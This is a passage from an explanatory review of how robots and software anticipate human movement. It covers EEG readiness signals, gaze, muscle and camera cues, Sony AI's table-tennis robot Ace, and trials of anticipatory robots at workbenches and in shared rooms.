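| Red light, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The share of trials in which a press beat the computer fell from about two in three to one in three. The timing makes this weaker evidence of foresight than it first appears. A press took 316 ms on average from the first muscle activity to the button. In the trials where people pressed despite the red light, most of the red lights came after the muscle had become active. So in those trials, the computer was mostly detecting movements that had already begun.

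Better evidence comes from the 40% of trials in the second and third stages in which the computer's forecasts were recorded but the red light never came on. Many of these forecasts came more than 200 ms before muscle activity, although most came around its onset. In trials where the red light did come on that early, people almost never moved. It seems that the computer had detected them preparing to move and that they then cancelled the movement.

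From about 200 ms before muscle activity, people could no longer stop themselves from starting to move, though they could often stop before the button went down. Schultze-Kraft calls this the point of no return. The nerve signal takes only 25 to 30 ms to travel from the brain to the calf, so the delay is mostly the time a person needs to see the light and halt a prepared movement. The 200 ms therefore partly reflects human reaction time, and a different test could give a different number. Verbaarschot and colleagues report that the method using sounds puts the point at about 130 ms. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) report in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that the point also varies from one movement to the next, so they advise against letting such signals trigger critical actions.

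Trials with a red light and no movement are the hardest to interpret, because a cancelled press and a false alarm look the same. Schultze-Kraft looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms that comes from different sources than the readiness potential. A classifier trained on those rhythms was right 58.9% of the time on these trials, compared with 50.5%, or chance, on the random red lights and about 65% when people visibly moved. This would fit with roughly half of the unclear trials being cancelled movements, but the estimate is crude because the rhythms probably change more once a movement is under way.

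### Working backwards from a known movement

Most studies of early signs analyze recorded movements rather than predicting them live. Researchers record many movements, align the recordings at the moment of movement, and test how long before that moment a classifier can still tell one kind of trial from another. This alignment, called time-locking, can make a signal look predictive even when it is useless for prediction.

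Rusconi, who also worked on the duel, and Valleriani showed this in *Predict or classify* (2016) by simulating a walker who steps left or right at random along a line with a wall at each end. Each wall has a button that lights a lamp, but the buttons have power only at rare, random moments. Every time a lamp lit, they stored the walker's preceding steps as a "left" or a "right" trial. These moments were so far apart that the walker's position did not help predict which lamp would light next.

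A standard classifier still distinguished left trials from right trials better than chance several steps before the lamp lit, and its accuracy rose to 100% at the end. This happened because the walker moves slowly, so if it's at the left wall now, it was probably on the left a few steps ago. When Rusconi and Valleriani let the walker jump from any position to any other in a single step, accuracy stayed at 50% throughout.

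The classifier's task was different from a robot's. Suppose the walker is one step from the left wall and the buttons have power on one step in a thousand. The chance that the left lamp lights on the next step is then one in two thousand. But if we already know that a lamp will light on that step, it must be the left one. Aligning the recordings at a known event gives the classifier the same kind of information, that an event is about to happen.

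Some researchers suspect that the readiness potential is partly a product of this effect. Lavazza describes the proposal that it reflects the rise and fall of background activity in the brain. If people with no particular reason to move tend to do so when that activity is high, then averaging backwards from their movements will show a steady rise. The average leaves out similar rises when nobody moved.

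For a robot, the relevant quantity is the probability that a person will move, given the signal:

$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{move})\,P(\text{move})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{move})\,P(\text{move}) + P(\text{signal}\mid\text{rest})\,P(\text{rest})}$$

Lew and colleagues ran a second experiment with two healthy people and two stroke patients. The hit rate peaked at about 80% on average, and for three of the four people the software wrongly detected preparation in about 10% of cases while they waited. If a worker with the same rates moved once a minute and the software checked every half second, one of the 120 checks each minute would come just before the movement and yield 0.8 correct detections on average. The other 119 would yield about 12 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 16 would be real.

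A fair test therefore gives the software only past data. The researchers fix the alarm threshold in advance and record continuously, including long stretches in which the person does nothing or changes their mind. They then report the lead time of the correct alarms and the number of false alarms per hour. The duel's silent trials come close to this, since the computer worked live and every forecast counted. But the participants had nothing else to do and moved on average 5.4 seconds after the green light, so a guess of "soon" was much more likely to be right than it would be for someone who may stand still for ten minutes.

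### Where people look

Gaze can show which object a person wants before they say so or reach for it. Huang and Mutlu (2016) built a robot arm that tracked a person's gaze, predicted which item they were going to ask for, and started to fetch it. It responded to requests and completed the task 2.5 seconds faster on average than a robot that waited to be asked. That is much more time than the tens of milliseconds at stake in a race to a bin. The robot could save this much because the person was still choosing from a list, which takes seconds.

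A glance is weaker evidence than that result suggests, because people also look at things they don't want. Blankertz and colleagues reviewed experiments that combined eye tracking with EEG to find out which pictures on a screen mattered to someone. The data from a single look weren't enough for a reliable answer, but when people scanned a mosaic of pictures from two categories, software could reliably identify the category that interested them. So a robot can get a good forecast from gaze by combining many looks, though this leaves it less time to act. Before a quick reach to a familiar bin, a person may look only once.

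### Muscle activity

In the reaching experiment by Lew and colleagues, skin electrodes detected biceps activity an average of 263 ms before the hand left the button. EEG detected the reach about 200 ms before that, but its accuracy peaked after the biceps became active.

Blankertz and colleagues describe how this could help in a car. Eighteen people in a driving simulator drove at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a car that sometimes braked hard. From about 200 to 1,000 ms after the brake lights came on, software that read EEG and leg muscle activity as well as the pedals recognised emergency braking better than software that read the pedals alone. A simple live version would have saved an estimated 130 ms, or 3.66 metres of braking distance. Tests with 20 drivers in a real car on a closed track gave similar detection results. But part of the signal was the brain's response to seeing the brake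 lights, and a car's own sensors can detect when the car ahead brakes without reading the driver's brain activity.

Muscle activity doesn't guarantee a movement either. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* describes small bursts in the muscle on trials where people cancelled a button press in time. In one set of recordings from a reaching arm, the muscle was quiet again 165 ms after the signal to stop. Similarly, *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that the force people applied to a sensor could start to drop without a movement following. They moved only when it fell below a certain level. Measuring force, unlike muscle activity, doesn't require electrodes on the person. A pressure-sensitive floor or tool handle might show someone shifting their weight or loosening their grip, though the experiment didn't test that.

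### The first part of the movement

Once the body is moving, an ordinary camera is enough to pick up signs of what a person will do next. In *Pose-Anchored Optical Flow for Low-Latency Human Action Anticipation in Human-Robot Teaming*, de Zoete Grundy, McCarthy and Fluke (2026) tried to reduce how much of an action a model has to see. Many models use only the positions of the joints, which change little at the start of an action. Their method, PoseOFF, adds optical flow, a measure of how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next, but only in a small patch around each joint. With a patch of five by five points, each joint has 50 numbers for local motion as well as three for its position. When someone begins to swing their arms, for example, the motion around the hands and elbows shows before the joints have moved far.

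The researchers added PoseOFF to three existing models and tested them on people who were not in the training data, using NTU RGB+D 60, a set of recordings of 60 kinds of action. They measured how much of each action a model with PoseOFF needed to match the original model's accuracy on the whole action.

| Model | Original, whole action seen | Share of action PoseOFF needs to match it | PoseOFF, whole action seen |
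| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoGCN++ | 83.5% | 50% | 88.9% |
| MS-G3D | 87.4% | 80% | 90.0% |
| ST-GCN++ | 84.8% | 80% | 88.9% |

So the best accuracy halfway through an action is about 84%, with 60 actions to choose from. In a harder set of 101 actions, filmed in uncontrolled conditions, the improved models also matched the originals after about half of the action, but the originals were only 47% to 63% accurate. On the NTU recordings, PoseOFF helped most with small hand movements, such as writing, typing and cutting nails, which is encouraging for work at a bench. It sometimes did worse than joint positions alone when part of the body was hidden, as in rowing.

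Aligning recordings to the start of the action inflates these figures too. Each clip contains one of the listed actions, so the model never has to decide whether a movement, such as a person scratching their nose, is the start of any of them. A robot also can't tell when it has seen half of an action, because it doesn't know how long the action will last.

PoseOFF's reported speed is promising, at about 7 ms per frame to prepare the input and another 17 ms for InfoGCN++ to classify the action. The 7 ms figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the method, which computes optical flow for whole frames before sampling it around the joints. For one representative video, they report that extracting full optical flow took 10.8 seconds and extracting PoseOFF took 0.72 seconds. They haven't yet tested the system live on a robot.

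### What a robot can read from outside

| Signal | Earliest useful sign | What it reveals | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain scan (Lavazza) | a few seconds before the person is aware of choosing | which of two actions | scanner |
| EEG (Lew and colleagues) | up to 460 ms before the hand moves | when | electrode cap |
| Gaze (Huang and Mutlu) | while the person is choosing | which object | eye tracking |
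| Muscles (Lew and colleagues) | 263 ms before the hand moves | that a movement is starting | electrodes on the skin |
| Body movement (de Zoete Grundy and colleagues) | 50% to 80% of the way through | which action | camera |

Without the person's cooperation, a robot can use only what a camera or another remote sensor picks up, roughly where the person is looking, how they are standing, and how they have begun to move. A car can use the same signs from a pedestrian at a kerb. EEG and muscle recordings need electrodes on the body, so they suit people who already wear equipment for their own benefit, such as users of prosthetic arms. Blankertz and colleagues think everyday uses of EEG to speed up people's actions are still far off, partly because the equipment has to be quick to put on and work for nearly everyone.

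Whether a camera's forecast comes early enough depends heavily on how long the action lasts. With 25 ms for processing, the robot arm that needs 300 ms to move finishes 325 ms after the robot recognises an action. If the robot recognises a one-second action halfway through, the arm finishes 175 ms before the person does. If it recognises a 500 ms reach halfway through, the arm finishes 75 ms after the person. To finish before the person in the second case, the robot needs a sign from before the reach begins, such as a look at the bin, or it has to infer from the order of the work which part comes next.

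## Does a fast robot need to predict at all?

A robot doesn't need to predict a movement if its camera and motors are quick enough to respond while the movement is happening. The clearest example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors, which Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo first showed in 2012. A high-speed camera films the person's hand as it comes down, software recognises the shape of the fingers within about a millisecond, and the robot hand makes the shape that beats it. The two hands seem to an onlooker to play at the same time, and the robot wins every round.

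The robot doesn't need a model of the person. The person's choice shows in their fingers before the hand has finished opening, and the rest of the movement takes longer than the robot needs to respond. If the robot had to commit before the fingers moved, it would win about one round in three, unless it had learned something about the person's habits.

### How Ace gets its time

Table tennis is harder because the robot also has to carry a racket to the ball. *LATTE-MV* (Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed rallies from online videos of professional matches and found an average of 0.56 seconds between one player's hit and the other's, with the ball travelling at 11.25 m/s. Sony AI gives the reaction time of elite players as 230 ms, during which a ball at that speed covers about 2.6 metres, almost the length of the table. Ace, Sony AI's table-tennis robot, has a latency of 20.2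 ms, during which the ball covers 23 cm. A player who waited for the opponent's hit before responding would have about 330 ms left to move and swing, while Ace would have about 540 ms.

Good players get some of that time back by watching the opponent before the hit, and Etaat and colleagues note that researchers often treat this skill as what separates experts from amateurs. Ace gets the time from its electronics. Nine cameras photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software triangulates its position to within millimetres. Three event-based sensors measure the ball's spin, which bends its flight and changes its bounce. Their pixels register only changes in brightness, so they can follow motion that an ordinary camera would blur. According to Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026), these sensors view the ball through swivelling mirrors and a telephoto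 lens. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* puts the sensing delay at 10.2 ms, about half of the total delay.

Physical ability doesn't explain the rest of Ace's advantage, because Sony AI gave the robot a reach and acceleration comparable to a person's. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) that it "cannot just win by hitting the ball faster than any human ever could".

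Ace moves its eight joints with a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Sony AI trained the policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries movements and is rewarded for good ones. During training, a second network, the critic, rated the policy's choices using the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy had only readings like those from real sensors. With this guidance, the policy learned to combine these imperfect readings to work out where the ball was going. Sony AI then ran the policy on the real robot without further tuning.

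Ace does predict, but only the ball's flight. Once the ball leaves the opponent's racket, its path depends on its speed, its spin and the air, and the opponent can no longer change it. The forecast can still be wrong. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says the team's physics model overestimated the drag on very fast shots, so it predicted that hard smashes would drop sooner than they did. The team discovered this only when stronger opponents began to hit that hard. In one rally the ball clipped the net and left its predicted path, and Ace adjusted its swing in time to return it.

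### Results against people

Sony AI's paper in Nature reports matches that its table tennis robot, Ace, played in April 2025. Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against players from Japan's professional leagues. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* describes the elite players as having more than ten years' experience and training about 20 hours a week. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals.

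The human players scored mostly with fast topspin shots, and they hit their winning shots harder than their usual ones. Ace's winning shots were much like its average shots, which suggests that it won points by returning the ball until the other player missed. It returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second (about 72 turns a second), but strong players can produce more than twice that much spin.

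Ace improved quickly after that. In December 2025 it beat three of four opponents, including one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven of them at least once.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date (2026) | External umpires | Matches Ace won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
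| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | no | 100% |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | no | 75% |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | no | 0% |
| Shiomi, second session | 32 | 18 March | no | 100% |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | no | 100% |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | yes | 33% |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | yes | 50% |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | yes | 100% |

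Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without external umpires. In the four sessions with external umpires, Ace won every match against the two women and at most half its matches against each of the two men. Ranking didn't predict the results well, since Ono, the only opponent Ace never beat, had a lower career-best ranking than the other three men it played. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, guessed after her match that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but around 50th among men, because men with more power or a better serve could break through its defence.

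The match format may also have made Ace look better than it is. All eight professionals were playing it for the first time, in best-of-three matches. Ace lost both of its 2025 matches against professionals and six games in total, so those matches must have been best of five. A shorter match gives a player less time to work out an unfamiliar opponent, and TechSpot's *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans* describes Ace's shot timing and selection as unconventional. Some of the listed games were also decided by a single point, ending 11–10 although the standard rules require a two-point lead. In the only rematch, however, Ace did better the second time. It won 75% of its matches in the first session against Shiomi and all of them three weeks later, though Sony AI was still improving the robot at the time.

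### What Ace observes of its opponent

Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, Ace seemed to be waiting there already. A robot that starts moving 20 ms after the hit would look much the same as one that had predicted her shots.

Sony AI describes tracking the ball's position and spin. An outside academic writes in Popular Science that the nine cameras also track the opponent and their racket. Even if that's right, it wouldn't show that the policy uses what they record. Dürr summarizes the task as estimating the ball's position and spin and letting the policy learn the rest.

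Ace also seems to take little account of its opponent when choosing shots. The 2026 version has nine skills, combining three directions (left, middle and right) with three kinds of spin, and the software samples one for each shot. Sony AI says this is meant to make the robot less predictable, and describes no link between the choice and the opponent's position. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says there is still room to improve its tactics (placement and pace within a rally) and its strategy over a whole match.

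One later change to the training does reward moving early. As Sony AI trained Ace on the shots of stronger players, the time available for each return shrank, so the team added a new term to the reward. In outline,

$$r \propto D\,\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta b}$$

where $D$ is the arm's dexterity at the moment of the hit (roughly, how freely it can move the racket from that posture), $\Delta t$ is the time between the ball's bounce and the hit, and $\Delta b$ is how far the robot's base moves in that time. Suppose two returns are alike except that the base travels 40 cm after the bounce in one and 10 cm in the other. The second earns four times as much from this term. The policy therefore learns to make its long movement before the bounce, which means working out from the early part of the flight where the ball will end up.

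Ace is anticipating the ball, although Sony AI calls the place it moves to a "pre-emptive" hitting position. The robot's reward includes nothing for moving before the opponent hits. So Ace's wins are evidence of very fast sensing and good physics, but they provide little evidence about forecasting people.

Robots that play racket sports are usually built without a model of the opponent. *Imitation-relaxation reinforcement learning for sparse badminton strikes via dynamic trajectory generation* divides the task into predicting the ball's path, choosing how to hit it and moving the arm, none of which requires such a model. In *Whole-Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis*, Nguyen, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) put a racket on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They estimated spin from the curve of the ball's flight rather than from the player's pose, because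 pose measurements are noisy.

### Robots that forecast the opponent

Some robots use the player's movement. *Opponent Hitting Behavior Prediction and Ball Location Control* describes a method that infers the type of spin from the opponent's stroke, as human players do, so it doesn't need a very fast camera or a marked ball. Etaat and colleagues went further and tried to forecast, before the opponent touched the ball, where it would go.

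Their motive was that many robots have slow motors. They simulated an industrial arm on a moving frame with a top speed of 2 m/s. In the baseline, the arm waited in the center until the opponent hit the ball, then immediately received the ball's true future path. No sensor could provide information that good, but the arm still returned only 49.9% of balls. Such a robot can improve only by moving faster or starting earlier. Starting 0.2 seconds earlier lets the arm travel up to 40 cm further, about half the distance from the middle of the table to its edge.

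The researchers needed far more examples than a laboratory could easily record to forecast the hit. They collected about 800 hours of match video, but only about 50 hours showed play, and they discarded almost half of that because the software had lost track of a player, the ball or the table. The rest gave them 73,222 exchanges, each running from one player's hit to that player's next. The software estimated the 3D positions of the players' joints and the ball in every frame. A transformer then learned to predict the next frame from the earlier ones, and by repeating this it could continue a rally past the opponent's hit.

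In the test, the model made its forecast 0.2 seconds before the hit. Conformal prediction turned the forecast into a region meant to contain the ball, and the arm moved near the middle of it. After the hit, the arm got the true path, as in the baseline. To compare this with perfect foresight, the researchers also gave the arm the true path before the hit.

| Start before the hit | No anticipation | Forecast | Perfect foresight |
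| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 49.9% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.2 s | 49.9% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| 0.4 s | 49.9% | 58.4% | 65.2% |

When the arm started 0.2 seconds early, the forecast raised the return rate by 9.1 percentage points, while perfect foresight would have raised it by 14.6. Starting 0.4 seconds early helped slightly more with perfect foresight, but the forecast was less accurate that early, and the return rate using the forecast fell.

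The forecast helps beyond learning where players usually hit the ball. When the researchers changed the arm's resting place to the average hitting position in their data, the baseline return rate rose to 52.9%, and the forecast still added 9.6 points. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers seem to have tried several settings on the same test exchanges and reported the best. With other settings for how far to trust the forecast, the return rate was 54.4% or 55.6%, still better than waiting.

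An early start should help most on wide shots, because the arm has furthest to go, but the forecast was usually too vague to help with these. Etaat and colleagues looked at balls that passed the robot's end more than 75 cm to either side of the centre, which is about the edge of the table. The predicted region was too wide to favour a side for 81% of those to the right and 58% of those to the left. When it did favour a side, it was correct about nine times in ten. Across the whole test set, regions built at this setting contained the ball's true position 65% of the time, so even a wide region could miss the ball.

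The training data may explain some of this. The reconstructed joints were off by 28 cm on average and the ball by 8.9 cm, and the software didn't reconstruct the angle of the racket at all. It also tended to lose winning shots that the other player didn't touch, because the method needed a second hit to determine the ball's path. Those are the shots that would be most useful for a robot to anticipate.

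Two of the same researchers had worked on an earlier version with more precise measurements and much less data. Rahmanian, Nachuri and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Uncertainty in Anticipatory Trajectory Prediction for a Ping-Pong Playing Robot*, filmed more than 2,000 real hits with four cameras and tracked markers on the rackets with eight more. A recurrent network took the player's joints, the racket's position and angle, and the ball's position, and made its first forecast 100 ms before the hit. Its typical error fell from 26 cm at that point to 17 cm at 10 ms before the hit.

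The robot in this study was simulated too, but the balls followed recorded paths. Without forecasts, it reached 144 of 223 balls. When it acted on every forecast at full speed, it reached 146, but its count for the 41 balls to the left fell from 24 to 20. The researchers had tended to hit more balls to the right than to the left, and the network's uncertain forecasts put the ball near the centre right, so the arm picked up speed in the wrong direction for balls to the left. Rahmanian and colleagues then let the arm move early only when the forecast lay well to one side, and more slowly when the forecast was older. This raised the total to 151, seven more than without forecasts. A difference that small could easily be chance, and they call the improvement marginal.

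The later study's larger gain probably comes from its larger dataset and its faster, professional shots, but the two robots and their baselines differ too much to tell. The earlier study's baseline waited until 100 ms after the hit to estimate the ball's path, while the later study's had the path immediately.

### What a table tennis court makes easy

Both forecasting studies used recorded opponents, who can't respond to what the robot does. A live player who saw the arm drift left before the hit could play to the right. So an early movement that helps against a recording might help less, or make the robot play worse, against a person watching for it. Ace avoids this risk by moving after the hit, when the opponent can no longer change the shot.

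The recordings also gave the time of the hit, so Etaat and colleagues' software made each forecast exactly 0.2 seconds before contact. A live robot would have to estimate that moment, though this is much easier than predicting when a worker will next reach for something, because the other player has to hit the ball within about half a second or lose the point. False alarms would far outnumber correct predictions if a detector were watching someone who moves once a minute, but they rarely arise when the rules require an action.

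Physics can predict a ball's path once the racket hits it, but a person reaching for something can redirect their hand until it lands. Physics can therefore predict the hand's path only a short way ahead. Fast sensing still helps a robot arm notice the change, but the arm then has to move in the time that remains. In the earlier example of the 500 ms reach, an arm with zero latency arrived at the same time as the hand, not before it.

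The sensing is also easier on a court. Ace relies on 12 sensors around a table of known size. Nguyen and colleagues used ceiling cameras for the ball and a motion-capture system for the robot's own position. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where 12 teams competed at table tennis, the humanoids had no onboard cameras. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), they relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table. They could not have rallied in a workshop without similar cameras installed there. A workshop also has several people in it, some partly hidden behind benches or each other.

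Table tennis also keeps the robot and the person at opposite ends of a table, with only a 40 mm ball passing between them. If the robot moves early to the wrong side, it loses a point, but an arm that makes the same mistake at a shared workbench may be moving towards the person's hand.

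## Does anticipation help robots that work beside people?

A robot working beside people at a bench or in a corridor is meant to save them time and keep out of their way. Trials with people have had mixed results on whether forecasts help it do this. The work finished sooner in some trials, while in others people preferred the robot that anticipated them but the work took longer. In one trial with 80 people, more accurate forecasts did not make people more productive.

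### From a forecast to a movement

A robot that predicts what a person will do next can fetch a part while the worker is still fitting the previous one, steer its arm away from where the worker is about to reach, arrive at a handover point at the same time as the person's hand, or move to one side of a corridor before anyone has to stop.

Steering shows most clearly how the forecast enters. The robots in a trial by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, generate 2,000 candidate movements for the next few seconds, give each a cost, steer by the cheapest, and start again up to 50 times a second. The cost has three parts:

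$$J = a_g J_{\text{goal}} + a_d J_{\text{people}} + a_o J_{\text{walls}}$$

The goal part grows with the distance left to travel, the people part with any intrusion into someone's personal space, and the walls part penalises leaving the room. The weights $a$ set how much each part matters. The forecast affects only the people part, because the software needs everyone's predicted position at each future moment to calculate how close a movement would bring the robot to them.

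Suppose a robot moving at 0.3 m/s is 0.6 m from the point where its path crosses a worker's, and the worker is 2 m from that point, walking toward it at 1 m/s. If the robot's plan is based on the worker standing still, the path looks clear and the robot carries on. If the plan is based on the worker continuing to walk, both will reach the point in two seconds, so slowing down or passing behind the worker is the better choice.

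### Help at the bench

Early trials suggested that anticipation helps. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (2015), Lasota and Shah compared a robot arm that planned its route around the worker's expected reach with one that took its usual direct route. People working with the arm that planned around them finished sooner, kept further from it and felt safer. A year later, Huang and Mutlu's gaze-tracking arm also saved time by starting to fetch items early.

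Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) gave a robot more to infer in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. A person lines up the two halves of each of four electrical connectors, in any order, and the robot arm pushes each pair together. The robot has to work out which connector is ready, and whether a person whose hand comes near it wants to guide the arm to a failed connector or is just reaching past.

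The software does this by updating a probability for each goal 30 times a second:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{movement}) \propto P(\text{movement}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

If the wrist moves as it would on the way to connector 3, the software raises the probability of connector 3. It also allows a 1% chance at each update that the person has changed goal, which amounts to assuming people keep a goal for about three seconds. Without that allowance, the probability of one goal could climb so high that the software would detect a change too late. The software counts a connector as lined up only after its probability has stayed above 80% for two seconds. Once the probability that the person wants to guide the arm has stayed above 90% for half a second, the arm moves to meet their hand.

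Ten people used four versions of the system, about six times each.

| Version | Time | Failed connectors | Person's average force | Felt safe (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64 s | 0 | 9.4 N | 4.3 |
| Robot pushes alone, person can't correct it | 103 s | 1.8 | not measured | 4.1 |
| Robot tracks intentions | 171 s | 0 | 1.3 N | 3.4 |
| Robot tracks intentions and checks for misreadings | 167 s | 0 | 1.0 N | 3.7 |

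The best anticipating version took 2.6 times as long as guiding the arm by hand. The two-second wait explains little of this, since it adds only eight seconds over four connectors. The arm also travelled nearly three times as far and had to move slowly near a person. But people spent less effort, 8.9 joules per trial instead of 31.8. For scale, 31.8 joules would lift a one-kilogram bag about three metres. The saving is tiny for one set of connectors, but it could matter over a shift, and people rated hand guidance as much more tiring.

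The robot also misread people. In 54 of the 116 trials with the two anticipating versions, it moved at least once towards someone's hand when the person wasn't asking for it. The version that checks for misreadings keeps comparing the hand's movement with the other goals and backs off if the hand is going elsewhere. Trials with at least one misreading took an average of 178 seconds with the check and 202 without it. Even so, people rated both anticipating versions as less safe than the two simpler robots, although only the gap between hand guidance and the version without the check was statistically significant. One participant felt unsafe because the robot was trying to avoid them and cooperate with them at the same time.

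Handovers show a similar trade-off. In a trial by Bo and colleagues, a wheeled robot met volunteers who were carrying an object. The volunteers rated the two forecasting behaviours higher than the reactive one for fluency and for doing the right thing at the right time. However, their ratings did not differ significantly on half of the 14 questions about the robot's usefulness, and trials in which the robot hinted at a nearer goal took 8.3 seconds longer on average. Part of that delay probably arose because the hint failed in 16% of trials to the nearest goals, and the robot then slowed down to ask the volunteer where to go.

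### Making way for people

A moving robot can benefit a lot from external sensors when it can't yet see a person. In a trial by Bultmann, Memmesheimer and colleagues (*Anticipating Human Behavior for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Mobile Manipulation*), 25 cameras around a laboratory tracked people and sent their positions and expected movement to a two-armed wheeled robot, so it could change its path before someone appeared from behind an obstacle. With this information, the robot's closest approach to a person rose from 8 cm to 50 cm, and the average distance rose from about 0.2 m to about 0.75 m.

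These figures come from five runs with two people. Also, the comparison robot had only its own sensors, so much of the gain may come from the cameras' view around corners rather than from forecasting. Testing a robot that received people's current positions from the same cameras, without a forecast, would have separated the two effects.

The same robot helped people carry tables. It had the intended layout of the room, so it could anticipate where its partner would grasp the table and put it down, and its arms gave way when the partner pushed or pulled. The work took 26 seconds less on average than it did without anticipation. But people in the comparison had to instruct the robot through a screen, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

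Forecasts can also make a robot too cautious. *MIT algorithm helps robots better predict human movement* (Chu, 2019) describes a test in a replica of a BMW factory, where a robot on rails delivered parts while workers crossed its path. The researchers had programmed the robot to stop briefly when someone passed, but it often froze long before they reached it. Its software compared each worker's path with recorded paths by distance alone, so when a worker paused or turned back, it couldn't determine how far through the path they were or when they would cross the rails. Lasota and Shah added timing to the comparison, reasoning that someone who has only just set out is unlikely to be on the way back already. The robot then froze less often, though Chu gives no figures.

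Better timing fixes a freeze caused by a poor forecast. Trautman and Krause described a harder case, the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot down a corridor three metres wide, each in the middle of their own half. The software's uncertainty about each person's position grows by half a metre to either side for every second it looks ahead. At one and a half seconds ahead, the two regions of uncertainty span the corridor. If the robot treats everything inside them as an obstacle, it finds no path and stops, although the people would easily have let it through.

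A more accurate forecast would shrink the regions, but a dense crowd might still leave no gap, even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People make gaps for each other as they approach, so Trautman and Krause proposed forecasting the people and the robot together. A planner that expects people to step aside can head for a gap that hasn't opened yet, though this only works if people do step aside for robots.

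### When better forecasts didn't help

Stratton and colleagues tested that assumption, and the value of accurate forecasts more generally, in a room 3.5 metres square. Pairs of people built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables, which made them cross the room repeatedly, while a robot drove between the tables, supposedly to monitor their progress. Forty people worked with Stretch, a slim 24.5 kg robot, at the University of Michigan, and forty worked with a 227 kg PR2 in Toulouse. Each person worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, and the other four used the same controller with different forecasts. The table gives each forecast's average displacement error over the next 4.8 seconds.

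| What the robot assumed about people | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They will stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| They will keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| They will move as a transformer trained on pedestrians predicts | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| They will share the work of avoiding collisions (CoHAN) | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

All of these errors are large for such a small room. With the same history and horizon, the constant-velocity model was off by only 0.39 m on the ETH and UCY pedestrian paths, but those pedestrians weren't stopping at a table every few steps. Someone walking at 1 m/s crosses this room in 3.5 seconds, so a 4.8-second forecast often has to predict what the person will do after they arrive.

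Lower forecast error did not bring the expected benefit. At both sites, people and the team as a whole reached fewer goals per second in trials with lower error. The direction of that link may mean little, because a person who walks quickly reaches more goals and also ends up further from any forecast. Ratings of workload and discomfort had no significant relationship with error, although people moved more smoothly when it was lower.

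One likely reason is that average error doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way. If it overestimates their speed by the same amount, the robot just waits unnecessarily. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with nearly equal error differed widely in how badly they misjudged people's speed and the directness of their paths.

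People also didn't cooperate as the models predicted. The researchers scored how much each party did to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving further into one. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and people −0.041, so on average people there made collisions with the small robot, Stretch, slightly more likely. CoHAN assumes that both sides share the work of avoiding collisions, and in Michigan its forecasts of people's movements were less accurate than assuming that they would stand still. People there often ignored Stretch and reached around it, while people in Toulouse may have yielded more because their robot, the PR2, is so big. But the two groups also differed in age and country, so the trial can't show that size was the cause.

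The robot that ignored people reached its own goals fastest, and people moved most smoothly around it. Some said it "seemed more predictable". But people felt more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the transformer. It was also practical only because every robot in the trial moved at 0.3 m/s or less, which gave people time to walk around it.

In this trial, forecasts that scored better on researchers' usual measures did not make the robot behave better. Accuracy may still matter, because the forecasts compared were all off by roughly a metre, and one that was off by 10 cm might have changed the robot's behaviour much more.

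### People forecast the robot too

Working together also depends on how well the person can tell what the robot will do. Researchers call a robot's movement legible if an observer can infer its goal early on. An arm that moves in a straight line towards one of two neighbouring bins may seem to be heading for either, while an arm that swings wide makes its goal clear sooner.

In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) had 24 people use a handheld grabber to take a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. The arm either set off at once on a fixed, smooth path, waited for the person to move, or continuously matched its progress to theirs. People's reaches were quicker and straighter when the arm went first than in the other two versions. Other experiments in the study found that people also did better when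 the arm slowed down smoothly at the end and when they could see early how the peg would be oriented. For handovers, then, it may help people more if the robot moves predictably than if it follows their movements closely, although participants were at no risk of being hit by the virtual arm.

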